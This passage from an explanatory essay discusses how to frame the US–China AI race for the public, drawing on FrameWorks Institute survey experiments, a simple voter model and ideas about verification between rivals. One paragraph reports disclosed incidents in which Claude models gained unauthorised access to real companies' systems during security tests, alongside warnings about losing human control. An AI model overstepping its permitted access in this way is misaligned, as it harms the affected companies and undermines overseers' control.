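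The factual claim is also open to dispute. Klaassen and colleagues call semiconductors China's main constraint, but note that the American advantage is shrinking as China invests in its own chips. Restrictions can therefore slow a rival now and make it more self-reliant later, and a speaker who mentions only the second effect leaves out evidence for the first.

### Wording that researchers have tested on AI

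The most detailed advice on how to talk about AI comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies public communication. The study draws on interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 people in all. It covers bias and power within American society, and none of the tested messages mentioned China or any other rival, so applying the findings to the AI race is another inference.

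The three survey experiments, which ran between July 2022 and March 2023, involved 7,867 adults. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of 32 short texts, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. A control group in each experiment read nothing. These are some of the differences that the FrameWorks Institute reports:

| Text | Belief | Difference from the control group |
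|---|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" the biases of society | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (could be chance) |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" the biases of society | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |

The effects are small, and with 32 texts and several sets of questions, chance alone would produce some statistically significant differences. The experiments also asked about support for regulation, but the published charts cover only beliefs. The charts are evidence that a short text can correct a misunderstanding, but they don't show whether it can persuade someone to support a policy.

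The finding on human involvement is probably the most useful for talking about the AI race. People who think a race is inevitable have no reason to discuss whether to run it. The institute's toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises speakers to present outcomes as the result of human choices and to avoid describing AI as an unstoppable force. A speaker discussing the race might say, "People decide how fast to build AI, and they can decide to test it first."

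Other recommendations may work poorly with this audience. The institute advises appealing to justice and giving examples of harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and its toolkit is explicitly for "progressive movements". Americans who care most about leading in AI are more likely to be older and Republican. A speaker who wants to reach them would need to find out whether the same appeals work.

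### When a persuasive message misleads

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this explanation seemed to reassure people who had said that AI might one day take over. The institute counts that as a success because these people could then concentrate on harms such as bias.

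But a system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. Chen's article mentions four incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 September 2026, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Someone who learns from the definition that people control AI will believe something the experts can't promise. A speaker who used that definition and then warned about loss of control would contradict herself.

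The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges a different drawback. People who hear that AI lacks human feelings may conclude that it is objective and makes no errors, so the institute advises speakers to explain human involvement and biased data as well.

Mentioning the race at all can also reduce support for a safety law. The voter in the weighted-sum model gives a law +4 for safety and −5 for helping China, and mildly favours it because safety has 60 per cent of her attention. A speaker then argues that China's progress is less harmful than people think. He persuades her to change the −5 to −4, but his argument makes China the main subject, which now has 60 per cent of her attention. Her opinion becomes 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so she now opposes the law even though he persuaded her about China.

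No study appears to have measured how often this happens with AI. If the risk is serious, it is safest to discuss outcomes without mentioning the race when the audience isn't thinking about China. If the audience already has China in mind, silence won't remove the worry, and the speaker has less to lose by addressing it. Two of the strategies, changing the contest and arguing that racing backfires, require discussing the race, so they make most sense for the second kind of audience.

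### Offering verification to people who fear a rival

Some listeners want their country to be ahead because they think a rival could use its lead to harm them. A speaker can treat this fear as reasonable and ask what evidence would reduce it. Calling the fear a bias is insulting and may be wrong. Assuring these listeners that China means well is hardly better, since the speaker can't know that it does and they have no reason to take her word for it.

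Suppose a citizen of country A will refuse the agreement if she sees more than a 5 per cent chance that B will use its lead to do damage of 100, and she currently puts that chance at 20 per cent. A friendly speech by B's president might lower it to 15 per cent, but she would still refuse. If inspectors could detect and stop four out of five attempts, the chance would fall to 4 per cent and she would accept, even though she trusts B no more than before.

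By this standard the Shenzhen understanding offers little. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is also hard to check, because a strike that a person approved may look the same from outside as one that a machine ordered. Burnham's proposal goes further by including independent checks, and he has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. But those checks are on whether developers manage their risks, so they wouldn't show the United States or China what the other's armed forces were doing.

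Smaller steps like those Xiao proposes, such as a way to discuss AI incidents, have Cold War precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements while they remained rivals. A hotline gives each side a chance to ask the other what happened before it reacts, though it doesn't verify anything.

A speaker could say, "We shouldn't have to trust China on AI, and China shouldn't have to trust us, so let's agree on things that both of us can check." This wording, too, is untested. It concedes that the rival may be dangerous, which could make people who had not thought much about it more afraid. It also commits the speaker to accepting what inspectors find. If they find that China is cheating, or if nobody can design an inspection that would catch cheating, listeners who want to stay ahead will have a stronger argument.
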